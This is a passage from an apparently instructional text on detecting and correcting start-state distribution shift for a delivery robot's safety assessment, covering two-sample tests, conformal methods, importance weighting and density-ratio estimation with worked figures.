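Visit counts are easier to interpret. For each kind of deployment start, the assessor counts how often the dataset contains it together with the action the new policy would take. Suppose 60 of the 100 rare test starts were beside a kerb, the new policy always reverses there, and the recorded policy reversed in 12 of them. Only those 12 are direct evidence about the new policy's first move. By Hoeffding's inequality, a success rate estimated from 12 attempts is uncertain by 39 percentage points either way. The same count is also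 useful for the states that follow in the next few seconds, which the assessor can get from a simulator or a supervised run.

Counting visits to each state does not work when states are continuous and no two are identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests measuring the average distance from a proposed action to its nearest neighbours in the dataset, and advises comparing actions only in similar states. Otherwise, driving at full speed beside a kerb would look familiar because full speed is common in the robot's data, even if the data contains no example of it beside a kerb. To judge whether a distance is large, the assessor can hold back some recorded steps and measure how far they are from the rest. As with the Wasserstein bound, the result depends on which differences the distance includes.

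Several models trained on the same data from different initial weights should agree where data are plentiful and may diverge elsewhere. Disagreement at a deployment start is a reason for distrust, but agreement is weak evidence of safety. Haroon and Fleming measured the overlap between the single steps that their models ranked in the top 1%. It ranged from 39% to 92% across tasks and training runs, and it didn't predict whether policies trained by reweighting single steps would be safe. Those policies failed on some of the tasks where the models were most consistent.

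All these checks assume that the dataset records everything that affected both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of road or weather conditions that the log omits. If those conditions also cause accidents, braking will look dangerous, and more records of the same kind won't correct the error. Liao and colleagues combine datasets from several places with extra variables that stand in for the missing ones, then apply pessimism to what remains uncertain. For the robot, the first question is why a person intervened before each manual recovery, since the operator may have seen something the sensors missed.

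## Testing for a start-state mismatch before deployment

The delivery robot's 20% share of rare starts is so far a forecast. The manufacturer can check it before the policy delivers any parcels by recording a sample of real deployment starts and comparing them with the starts in the test record, using a two-sample test. The test reduces the difference between the two sets to one number and raises an alarm if a number that large would be unlikely when both sets come from the same distribution. The false-alarm level is the accepted chance of an alarm when the distributions are the same, usually 5%. The power is the chance of an alarm when they differ.

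1. Collect the sample. Couriers set the robot down where they would in normal service, with its sensors on and its motors off, and it records each starting state. The tests assume independent starts, so the sample should come from many streets and days, not from one wet morning.
2. Choose a representation, meaning the features on which to compare starts. Both sets need the same sensors, or the test may detect nothing but a new camera.
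3. Run one of the tests below.
4. Locate the difference by looking at the starts that most distinguish deployment from training.
5. Decide. After an alarm, put the new mix into the bounds and plan further tests for the starts that became more common. Without an alarm, work out how large a mismatch the test could have missed.

Sampling with the motors off misses manual recoveries, because they happen only after the policy gets stuck. The frequency of recoveries has to come from the test record or a supervised trial. The calculations below assume that the sample contains kerb starts and recoveries at their true rates.

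### Counting rare starts

If a person can label each start as ordinary or rare, counting the rare ones is enough to test for a mismatch. Suppose the manufacturer collects 20 starts. Under the training mix, the probability of no rare starts is 81.8%, of exactly one is 16.5%, and of two or more is 1.7%. Raising an alarm at two or more rare starts therefore keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. If 20% of deployment starts are rare, the test raises an alarm with probability 93%.

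Such a small sample is enough only because the engineers already knew which starts to count. If nobody had thought of kerbs, the test would have to detect the difference in the sensor data.

### A classifier that separates training from deployment

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the search for a difference into an ordinary classification problem:

1. Take equal numbers of training and deployment starts, and label them 0 and 1.
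2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out starts.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is further above 50% than coin tosses would plausibly produce.

The classifier also helps to locate the difference, because the starts that it most confidently assigns to deployment show what has changed.

For the robot, even the best possible classifier is barely better than chance. It assigns rare starts to deployment and ordinary starts to training, so it is right about 99% of the training starts and 20% of the deployment starts, an average of 59.5%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power with n held-out starts and a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε. At a 5% false-alarm level it is

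power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 20 deployment starts, the manufacturer could train on ten and hold back ten, along with ten training starts. The formula then gives a power of 21%, even if the classifier somehow learned the best rule from so few examples. Matching the 93% from counting would take about 266 held-out starts, half of them from deployment.

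A permutation test can avoid some of this loss. Most starts are ordinary in both sets, so the classifier's accuracy varies less than it would if each prediction were a coin toss. The test measures the actual variation by shuffling the labels of the held-out starts many times and recomputing the accuracy each time. With 80 held-out starts and the best rule, this raises the power from 52% to about 84%.

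### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no training. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are:

MMD² = (average similarity of two training starts) + (average similarity of two deployment starts) − 2 × (average similarity of a training start and a deployment start)

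If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the terms cancel. A common kernel is exp(−distance²/σ), with σ set from the typical distance between samples. Gretton and colleagues show that with this kernel the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. With some other kernels, it can be zero even when the distributions differ. For example, a degree-two polynomial kernel cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance.

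A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the training and deployment starts, then repeatedly shuffling their labels and recomputing MMD², often a thousand times or more. The test raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that such tests keep their stated false-alarm level at any sample size. MMD² means little without its threshold because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes, values from different kernels are not comparable.

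If the similarity is 1 for two starts from the same group and 0 otherwise, the robot's MMD² is 0.19² + 0.19², or about 0.072. Gretton and colleagues also derive a threshold that holds for every distribution and needs no shuffling. With m starts from each set, the threshold for MMD is about 4.9/√m, which falls below the robot's true MMD of 0.27 only at about 330 starts from each set. They describe such thresholds as conservative, and a permutation test would need fewer starts.

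Subtracting each start's average similarity to the deployment set from its average similarity to the training set shows where the two sets differ. The result is lowest where starts are most over-represented in deployment. In this case, those are starts beside kerbs and after recoveries.

### One test for each feature

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks one feature at a time, such as the distance to the kerb. For every possible value, it compares the share of training starts below that value with the share of deployment starts below it, and takes the largest difference.

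Running many such tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, at least one false alarm occurs 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. If "rare" were one of 32 yes-or-no features, it would take three rare starts among 20, rather than two, to raise an alarm, and the power would fall from 93% to 79%.

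Tests on single features also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all starts are wet and half are beside a kerb, in both training and deployment. If the wet starts were all on open pavement in training but are all beside kerbs in deployment, each feature is still as frequent as it was in training.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the three approaches on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts such as added noise, rotation and the removal of some or all images of one class, then counted how often each method detected them at the 5% level:

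| Method | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per output of an existing image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the two sets | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the correction, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. The classifier needed far more data. These percentages depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages themselves.

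### Why the absence of an alarm proves little

Write A for the set of starts that a classifier assigns to training. On equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy is ½ × (1 + Q(A) − P(A)), where Q is again the training distribution and P the deployment distribution. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A), so, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, show,

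2 × (accuracy − ½) ≤ TV.

Equality holds only for the best possible classifier. Subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) from the measured accuracy accounts for the limited number N of held-out starts, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the robot's classifier scored 59.5% on 4,000 held-out starts, the total variation distance would be at least 0.15 with 95% confidence.

A classifier can therefore reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the distributions are the same or that the classifier is poor. The earlier bound on the new failure rate, p + TV, needs an upper limit on TV, so the classifier's estimate is unsuitable because it is only a lower limit. For example, a classifier that ignored kerbs would score 50%, which would put TV at zero. The bound would then equal the old failure rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

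Every other test has the same problem. Gretton and colleagues show that at a fixed sample size, no two-sample test can guarantee detecting a difference without assumptions about how the distributions differ. Suppose the robot's training starts are spread continuously over the pavement. For deployment, someone picks 10,000 exact spots at random from the same distribution and uses only those, each with equal probability. In more than 60% of samples of 100 deployment starts, no spot appears twice, and such a sample looks exactly like 100 new training starts, even though the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

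More often, a test gives false reassurance because the sample is too small. If one of the 20 collected starts is rare, the counting test does not flag a mismatch. But the 95% upper limit on the share of rare starts is 21.6%, above the 20% share at which the robot's failure rate is ten times as high. Even with no rare starts among the 20, the limit is 14%. Ruling out a share above 2% takes 149 starts with no rare ones. Reporting the upper limit is therefore much more informative than reporting only that the test was passed.

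The representation used in the test may also omit the features that matter. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that compressing the inputs can hide a shift, though they expect this to be rare unless someone causes it deliberately. With a robot, it can happen by accident. Suppose the assessor compares the policy's chosen actions, and the policy fails beside kerbs because it treats them like open pavement. The policy then chooses the same actions in both places, so the test misses exactly the starts where the policy fails. A sample of starts also cannot reveal a change in dynamics, such as one caused by worn tyres.

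Finally, a shift may affect only a small region of states. When Rabanser and colleagues altered every image, their best method detected the shift in 64% of cases with 100 samples and 86% with 10,000. When they altered only 10% of the images, it detected the shift in 25% and 66% of cases. The steel ramps, at 0.1% of deployment starts, are much harder to detect. If the robot always fails on them, they add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, which doubles the figure on the data sheet. Yet a sample needs about 3,000 starts for a 95% chance of including at least one ramp. A classifier that relied only on ramps would be right 50.05% of the time, and by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, detecting that advantage with 80% power would take about six million held-out starts.

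### A test on real road data

Companies that test self-driving cars can't choose the traffic their cars meet, so a new software version may look better only because traffic was easier the week it was tested. Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, built a procedure to detect, locate and correct for such differences in traffic. They used about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of other road users cutting in near the test car. They compressed each recording into 64 numbers with a neural network, then used a classifier to try to separate recordings from different weeks or regions. They kept the car's software version fixed in each comparison.

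The classifier distinguished between different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.07. It distinguished between different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.33. Accuracy varied among the six types of classifier, but all of them showed a larger difference between regions than between weeks. The weekly difference was much harder to detect with smaller training sets.

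Lu and colleagues then decide what to do from a lower confidence limit on the accuracy. Below 51%, they treat the difference as too small to pursue. Between 51% and 60%, they look for the regions responsible. Above 60%, they report a widespread shift and stop, because nearly every kind of traffic differs. They don't rely on p-values, which can be the same for shifts of very different sizes. In an artificial example, a local shift and a much larger global one both gave p = 0.012, the smallest value possible with their few dozen shuffles, while the accuracies were 53.1% and 64.9%.

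To locate a shift, the method finds each recording's nearest neighbours in the 64-number representation and counts how many come from the second period. Without a shift, about half should come from it. A binomial test picks out neighbourhoods with a clear imbalance, and a correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among them. The weekly comparison showed that U-turns had become more common and cut-ins by large vehicles less common. It also revealed temporary roadworks that made the car slow down.

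The last step corrects the old measurement by giving recordings in the mismatched regions more or less weight. The measurement was the share of recordings with a driving-discomfort score above a set limit. For two later weeks, the corrected estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the measured values. Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise on traffic of all kinds, with about 90,000 recordings a day, using the first day to predict the next two:

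| Day | Estimate from day 1 | Corrected estimate | Measured value | Relative error before | Relative error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1.100% | 1.141% | 1.149% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Day 3 | 1.100% | 1.165% | 1.176% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

These are good results for mild shifts and fairly common events, but they don't show that the correction would work for a failure rate of 0.1% and a density ratio of 20. The recordings also include the car's own driving, so they exist only after the policy has run. A check before deployment has only the start states.

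The method leaves out neighbourhoods where one of the two periods is almost absent, because no reliable weight exists there. But for a safety case, deployment starts with no training neighbours are the most important finding, so they belong on a separate list for physical tests. The search results also depend heavily on the representation. With 128 numbers per recording instead of 64, the classifier still detected a shift, but the search found no mismatched regions. With 10 numbers, it found scattered regions that hardly overlapped with those found with 64.

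### Harmful and harmless shifts

A detectable shift may do no harm. In the weekly comparison by Lu and colleagues, the share of uncomfortable recordings fell only from 6.24% to 6.08%, although the total variation distance was at least about 0.07. The failure rate stays the same when probability moves between starting states that have the same chance of failure. If the delivery robot moved to another district with equally easy pavements, a classifier could recognise the new district almost every time while the failure rate stayed at 0.1%.

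Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers generally treat as random. The handwritten sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set, and a statistical test on them gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. To judge whether a shift was harmful, they labeled the inputs that a classifier most confidently assigned to deployment and checked the model on them. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than samples. For the robot, it means supervised runs from the starts that look most typical of deployment. Those starts are not a random sample, so their failure rate is a warning sign and not an estimate of the overall rate.

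*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes Detectron, a test for harm that needs no new labels. The test relies on the fact that several classifiers can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on other inputs, like "always safe" and "safe unless beside a kerb" in the earlier example. Detectron trains up to five new classifiers to match the training labels while contradicting the deployed model on the deployment inputs. All the contradictions together carry less weight in training than a single training label, so the new classifiers should contradict the model only where the training data don't settle the answer. Detectron then repeats this procedure 100 times with fresh inputs from the training distribution. It raises an alarm if contradicting the model was easier on the deployment inputs than in 95 of the 100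 repetitions.

Ginsberg and colleagues tried Detectron on photographs, on tissue slides from different hospitals and on heart-disease records from several countries' health systems. The table gives the power at a 5% false-alarm level for the version that measures how uncertain the combined predictions are:

| Data | Samples | Classifier two-sample test | Best of seven rivals | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
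| Photographs | 10 | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Photographs | 50 | 4% | 74% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 11% | 42% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 59% | 89% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) shows that Detectron can raise a false alarm on a harmless shift, because a contradicting classifier can exist even where the deployed model is right. It proposes monitoring a stream of inputs instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors more generally for needing the training data after deployment and for ignoring how much a shift affects performance. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) keeps the Detectron framework but changes the objective for training the contradicting classifiers.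 The new objective is equivalent to the old one when there are two classes, so it can help only with three or more. Detectron works on classifiers, so it could check the robot's kerb detector but not its whole policy.

### Single starts and streams of starts

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new start is. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, scores each start by its distance to its nearest neighbour, then computes the share of starts with a smaller score, breaking ties at random. If the mix of starts hasn't changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one minus the share serves as a p-value. A start whose score is higher than 99% of the others has a p-value of about 0.01. Handing over every start with a p-value below 0.01 would interrupt about 1% of starts if the mix stayed the same.

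This would catch a tram track that no test episode included, but not the robot's actual problem. The test record contains 100 rare starts, so a new start beside a kerb has close neighbours and looks normal. Only the frequency of such starts has changed, and that can't be detected from a single start. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise notes that methods designed for single inputs often miss changes in the population.

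A conformal martingale accumulates evidence over a stream of start states. It works like a gambler who begins with a capital of 1 and bets at each new start state that the p-values are not evenly spread. The bets are fair, so without a shift the capital stays at 1 on average. Raising an alarm when the capital passes 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream at or below α. By contrast, running an ordinary test at the 5% level on fresh data every day for 20 days has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

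Because the robot's groups are known, the gambler can use the density ratios as bets. Each rare start multiplies the capital by 20 and each ordinary start by 0.81. Under the training mix, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 1, so the bet is fair. Under the deployment mix, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.43 per start, which is the KL divergence from the earlier table. The capital reaches 20, the alarm threshold for α = 5%, after about ten starts on average. A gambler who knows neither the groups nor the ratios has to learn how to bet from the p-values and will usually need longer.

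Majumdar applied such a martingale to simulated robot demonstrations in which the colour of the table changed slightly after each third of the data. The martingale rose sharply soon after the change, on both the raw images and the features an ordinary policy had learned. Majumdar then trained a policy whose features keep the martingale low, which makes the policy less sensitive to colour. An assessor should not test for shifts on features trained this way, because those features could hide a harmful change as well as a harmless one.

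### A test that certifies low error

The tests so far ask whether two distributions differ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask instead whether a classifier will be accurate in deployment. Their algorithms receive labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either reject or accept and output a classifier. An algorithm has to satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

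- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

A one-dimensional example shows how a test that accepts the deployment starts can provide a real guarantee. Suppose turning on the spot is safe beyond some fixed distance from the kerb and unsafe within it. In the training data, the largest unsafe distance is 28 cm and the smallest safe one is 30 cm. A classifier with its threshold at 29 cm can be wrong only between 28 and 30 cm. If none of 3,000 deployment starts falls in that gap, its error in deployment is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if starts beside a kerb are far more common in deployment than in training, because a difference between the two distributions matters only where the training data leave open whether turning is safe.

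With many features, the corresponding classifier is a halfspace, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The number of samples needed to check the uncertain region can then grow exponentially with the number of features, so Klivans and colleagues also use moments, which are averages of products of features. Their test rejects if any moment up to degree k differs noticeably between training and deployment.

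This works because the true rule is bounded below by one polynomial and above by another, and the average squared gap between them is small on the training inputs. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If enough moments match, the gap is also small in deployment, and a polynomial that fits the training labels will fit the deployment labels too.

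The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a normal distribution or random values of ±1, and the true rule must belong to a simple class, such as halfspaces or small decision trees. If no rule in the class is right in both training and deployment, the error bound weakens to a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the best joint error from the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ.

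Computing time can also be prohibitive. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs and a nonzero λ, it grows like the number of features raised to a power of roughly 1/ε². At an error ε of 0.1%, that power is about a million. If a halfspace is exactly right, the power is only about log(1/ε). For some richer classes, such as convex sets, every algorithm of this kind needs time exponential in the number of features.

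The completeness condition also does not guarantee acceptance when the shift is tiny. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), Goel, Shetty and colleagues note that the moment test can reject when the total variation distance is far smaller than ε. Their version first removes outliers from the deployment sample, and accepts shifts up to roughly ε. The robot's distance is 0.19, far above an ε of 0.1%, so this version may still reject, but a rejection is not evidence that the classifier is unsafe.

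A classifier that passes testing is only one component of the robot. If it makes 200 decisions per episode, an error rate of 0.1% per decision allows a mistake in up to 20% of episodes. Testing it on a sample of start states covers only the first decision in each episode.

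## Re-estimating the failure rate by reweighting old episodes

If only the starts have changed, the old episodes can yield an estimate of the new failure rate as well as a worst-case bound. Importance weighting counts each episode in proportion to how much more or less common its start has become. Write w(s) for the density ratio P(s)/Q(s). Then

new failure rate = sum over s of P(s) × f(s) = sum over s of Q(s) × w(s) × f(s).

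The last expression is an average over training starts, which the test record can estimate. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by the number of all episodes. For the delivery robot, this gives

(5 × 0.81 + 5 × 20) / 10,000 = 1.04%.

The identity holds only if every deployment start had some chance of appearing in testing. If the manufacturer had tested only the 9,900 ordinary starts, each would have a weight of 0.8, and the estimate would be a misleadingly low 0.04%. The manufacturer could detect the problem by averaging the weights, which should come to 1. The missing 0.2 is the share of deployment starts that fall in the support gap.

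### How much the old episodes are worth

The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) uses it to judge whether a weighted guarantee is reliable, since a value far below the actual count means that a few heavy episodes dominate. For the robot it is

10,000² / (9,900 × 0.81² + 100 × 20²) ≈ 2,150.

Even this figure is too optimistic, because it ignores the link between weight and failure, and the robot fails most often from the starts with the largest weights. The estimate of 1.04% has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, roughly what 500 episodes drawn from the deployment mix would give.

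Nearly all of the estimate comes from 5 failures in 100 rare starts. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that failure rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Multiplying both ends by 20% and adding 0.04% for ordinary starts gives a deployment failure rate between about 0.4% and 2.3%. The upper end is below the 3.4% that the density-ratio bound gave after allowing for limited testing, because reweighting also uses the record of which starts failed.

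### Normalised and clipped weights

Suppose the test starts were drawn at random, and 120 of the 10,000 were rare instead of 100, with 6 failures among them and 5 among the ordinary ones. Plain weighting gives a failure rate of 1.24% but a success rate of 102.6%, because the weights now add up to about 10,384. Self-normalised weighting divides by that total instead of by the number of episodes, which gives a failure rate of 1.19% and a success rate of 98.8%. It also works when the weights are known only up to a constant factor. However, it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, and it hides a support gap by rescaling the weights to average 1.

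Neither method fully removes the effect of having drawn 20 extra rare starts. Engineers can remove it by computing each group's failure rate separately and combining the rates 80 to 20, which gives 1.04%. They can also remove it by replacing the true training share of 1% with the observed share of 1.2%, which lowers the rare weight to 16.7. An estimated ratio can therefore be better than the true one. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that this can happen when engineers fit a parametric model of the ratio to the same inputs they reweight. It also shows that self-normalised weights are as precise as possible only if the ratio is uncorrelated with the outcome in deployment. The robot fails more often where the ratio is large, so the group-by-group calculation is the better choice.

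Clipping replaces every weight above a cutoff with the cutoff. A cutoff of 10 would halve the robot's standard error to 0.22 points but also lower the estimate to 0.54%, about half the true rate. With plain weights, clipping can only lower an estimated failure rate, so an assessor should add back the most it could have removed, which is the average amount by which weights exceed the cutoff. Here that is 0.01 × (20 − 10) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, which is too large a correction for the result to be useful.

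Clipping is suitable when only a tiny share of deployment starts have extreme weights. Steel ramps have a ratio of 1,000 and make up 0.1% of deployment starts, so a cutoff of 100 can lower the estimated failure rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. That cutoff is the square root of a sample size of 10,000. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a cutoff that grows with the square root of the sample size, following an earlier result that this balances bias against variance.

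### Estimating the density ratio

The manufacturer could count kerb starts because it knew that kerbs mattered. Without that knowledge, it has to estimate the ratio from sensor data, for example by reusing the classifier from the two-sample test. If the classifier assigns probability c to a start having come from deployment, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). A rare start should get c = 95.2%, which gives 0.952/0.048, or about 20. But the ratio would be 13 at c = 93% and 32 at c = 97%, so an error of about two points moves the estimated failure rate to 0.7% or 1.7%, respectively.

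Least-squares fitting avoids the classifier. The squared error of a candidate function g, averaged over training starts, is

average of (g − w)² = (training average of g²) − 2 × (deployment average of g) + a constant.

The middle term uses the identity again, because weighting training starts by w turns their average into a deployment average. So everything that depends on g can be computed from unlabelled starts. For the robot's rare group, minimising 0.01 × g² − 2 × 0.20 × g gives g = 20. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights that make the training averages of many features match the deployment averages.

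Whichever method the manufacturer uses, a small deployment sample makes the estimate imprecise. If 4 of 20 collected starts are rare, the 95% interval for their share is 6% to 44%. The failure rate could then be from 0.3% to 2.2%, even without counting uncertainty about how often the robot fails from each type of start.

Ratios with no upper limit are even harder to estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the ratio of the deployment distribution to a mixture of the deployment and training distributions. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back to w. The conversion magnifies errors when w is large. At w = 20, the relative ratio is 1.905, and overestimating it by 1% turns 20 into 25.

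Their bound on the root-mean-square error of w over training inputs shrinks like

n^(−(ι/(2ι + 1)) × (1 − 4/m)),

where n is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio and is at least 1/2, and m is the order of a finite moment of w. The bound therefore shrinks only if w has a finite moment above the fourth. With all moments finite and ι = 1/2, halving it takes about 16 times as much data. To use the weights in learning a function from 10,000 labelled examples without losing the near-optimal rate, the theory asks for about 100 million unlabelled inputs at that smoothness, leaving out constants.

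Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove nearly optimal rates for neural networks when large ratios are sufficiently rare. The rate gets slower with each added feature, and their simulations show how much. They trained networks on inputs from gamma distributions, whose true ratio is known, and measured the squared error at deployment inputs over 100 repetitions:

| Features | Mean squared error, 200 samples | Mean squared error, 3,000 samples | Error relative to typical ratio, 3,000 samples |
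|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 23% |
| 5 | 64 | 37 | 54% |

The last column divides the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square true ratio because the ratios also grow with the number of features. A robot's camera image has far more than five features.

Xu and colleagues also compared training a regression network with and without weights. Unweighted training had the lowest deployment error in all 18 settings, lower even than training with the true ratio. With 3,000 examples and little noise, the error was 0.12 unweighted, 0.19 with the true ratio and 0.33 with an estimated ratio. This fits the earlier point that a correctly specified model needs no reweighting. Estimating a failure rate still requires the weights, because the unweighted estimate is 0.1% however many episodes there are.

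### Weights on a learned representation

Much of the difference between training and deployment may be unrelated to failure. Suppose 10% of the robot's test starts and 50% of its deployment starts are in the morning, and the time of day affects neither failures nor the share of rare starts. Including the time of day in the weights then cuts the effective sample size from 2,150 to about 775 without reducing bias.

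*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the outcome, then estimates the density ratio on those numbers. If the compression keeps everything relevant to the outcome, the weight at each compressed point is the average of the original weights over all inputs mapped to that point. In that case the weighted average stays correct and its variance cannot increase. In one of the paper's models, a shift of size τ in an irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the prediction error by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 would multiply it by about 11.

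But if the representation omits the kerb, every weight becomes 1 and the estimate returns to 0.1%. The covariate shift assumption also fails, as it does whenever the recorded input omits the kerb. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this violation in their general error bound, but measuring that term requires outcomes from deployment. A network trained to predict failure from ten examples could easily miss the kerb.

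In the experiments, weights computed from the representation gave the highest accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy was 91% with these weights, 85% with the same representation but no weights, and 82% with weights computed from the original inputs. But with pretrained image features, the method scored below all ten competing methods in three of four transfers between photo collections. The experiments also used softened weights, raised to a power of at most 1, which can leave part of the shift uncorrected.

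### Adjusting a prediction margin for new starts

Some guarantees concern a margin rather than a failure rate. Suppose the robot predicts its stopping distance and adds a margin that should cover the prediction error 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction sets this margin by sorting the errors from calibration runs not used in training and picking a threshold that about 95% of them fall below. The 95% guarantee holds for a new run from the same distribution, whatever the predictor.

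Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to new input frequencies. Each calibration run i gets the share

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_m + w_new)

of the total weight, where w_new is the density ratio at the new start. The share belonging to w_new goes to an imaginary error of infinite size. The margin is the smallest value at which the shares of all errors up to it add up to 95%. If the ratio is known, the margin covers the error in at least 95% of deployment runs.

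Suppose the errors follow exponential distributions with a mean of 2 cm for ordinary starts and 6 cm for rare ones. The 95% margin under the training mix is 6.1 cm, which covers only 89% of runs under the deployment mix. Weighting raises the margin to 9.3 cm and restores 95% coverage on average across starts. However, the new margin covers 99% of runs from ordinary starts and only 79% from rare ones.

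The infinite error is a useful safeguard. With 100 calibration runs, one of them rare, a new kerb start would carry 20/120 of the weight, or 17%. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin at a kerb requires a total calibration weight of at least 380.

The 95% also averages over the calibration sets that the manufacturer might have collected. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies the coverage of the one margin that is actually used. For a permitted miss rate α, the effective number of calibration runs is m divided by the average density ratio over the fraction α of deployment where the ratio is largest. In the paper's example, a subgroup rises from 0.05% to 1% of the population. Its ratio is 21, but the average over the top 5% is 5.2. The robot's rare starts fill the whole top 5%, so 10,000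 calibration runs count as 500. Setting the margin at the 97.4% level instead of 95% would guarantee 95% coverage for at least 95% of calibration sets, and would increase the robot's margin to 12.6 cm.

The chi-squared divergence determines how fast the coverage error shrinks. Pournaderi proves that the usual 1/√m rate for the weighted distribution of errors holds exactly when this divergence is finite, even if the ratio has no upper limit. With heavier tails, convergence is slower and margins based on a normal approximation are invalid.

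Estimated weights weaken the coverage guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio must be known or well approximated for coverage to be correct. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives a low-dimensional example as its only demonstration that estimated ratios work. The loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights, a bound that Pournaderi credits to Lei and Candès. If the manufacturer believed that rare starts would make up 10% of deployment when the true share was 20%, the bound would allow a loss of 10 percentage points. In the stopping example, coverage actually falls by 2.6 points, from 95% to 92.4%.

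The actual loss can be smaller because only weight errors related to the prediction error matter. An assessor cannot determine its size from the calibration data because, as Pournaderi points out, the same calibration runs and estimated weights are consistent with either deployment mix. An assessor who uses a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty should re-estimate the weights in every resample, since Pournaderi shows that holding them fixed gives the wrong spread.

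### A policy that has never run

So far the old episodes came from the policy under assessment. If the manufacturer has retrained the robot and has logs only from the old policy, it needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's performance from another's data. The weight of an episode becomes

P(s₀)/Q(s₀) × π_new(a₀ | s₀)/π_old(a₀ | s₀) × π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁) × …

The dynamics cancel as before, but every decision now adds a factor to the episode's weight. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first action 57% of the time. Over 200 decisions, this small change reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 206. The new mix of starts reduces it further, to about 44.

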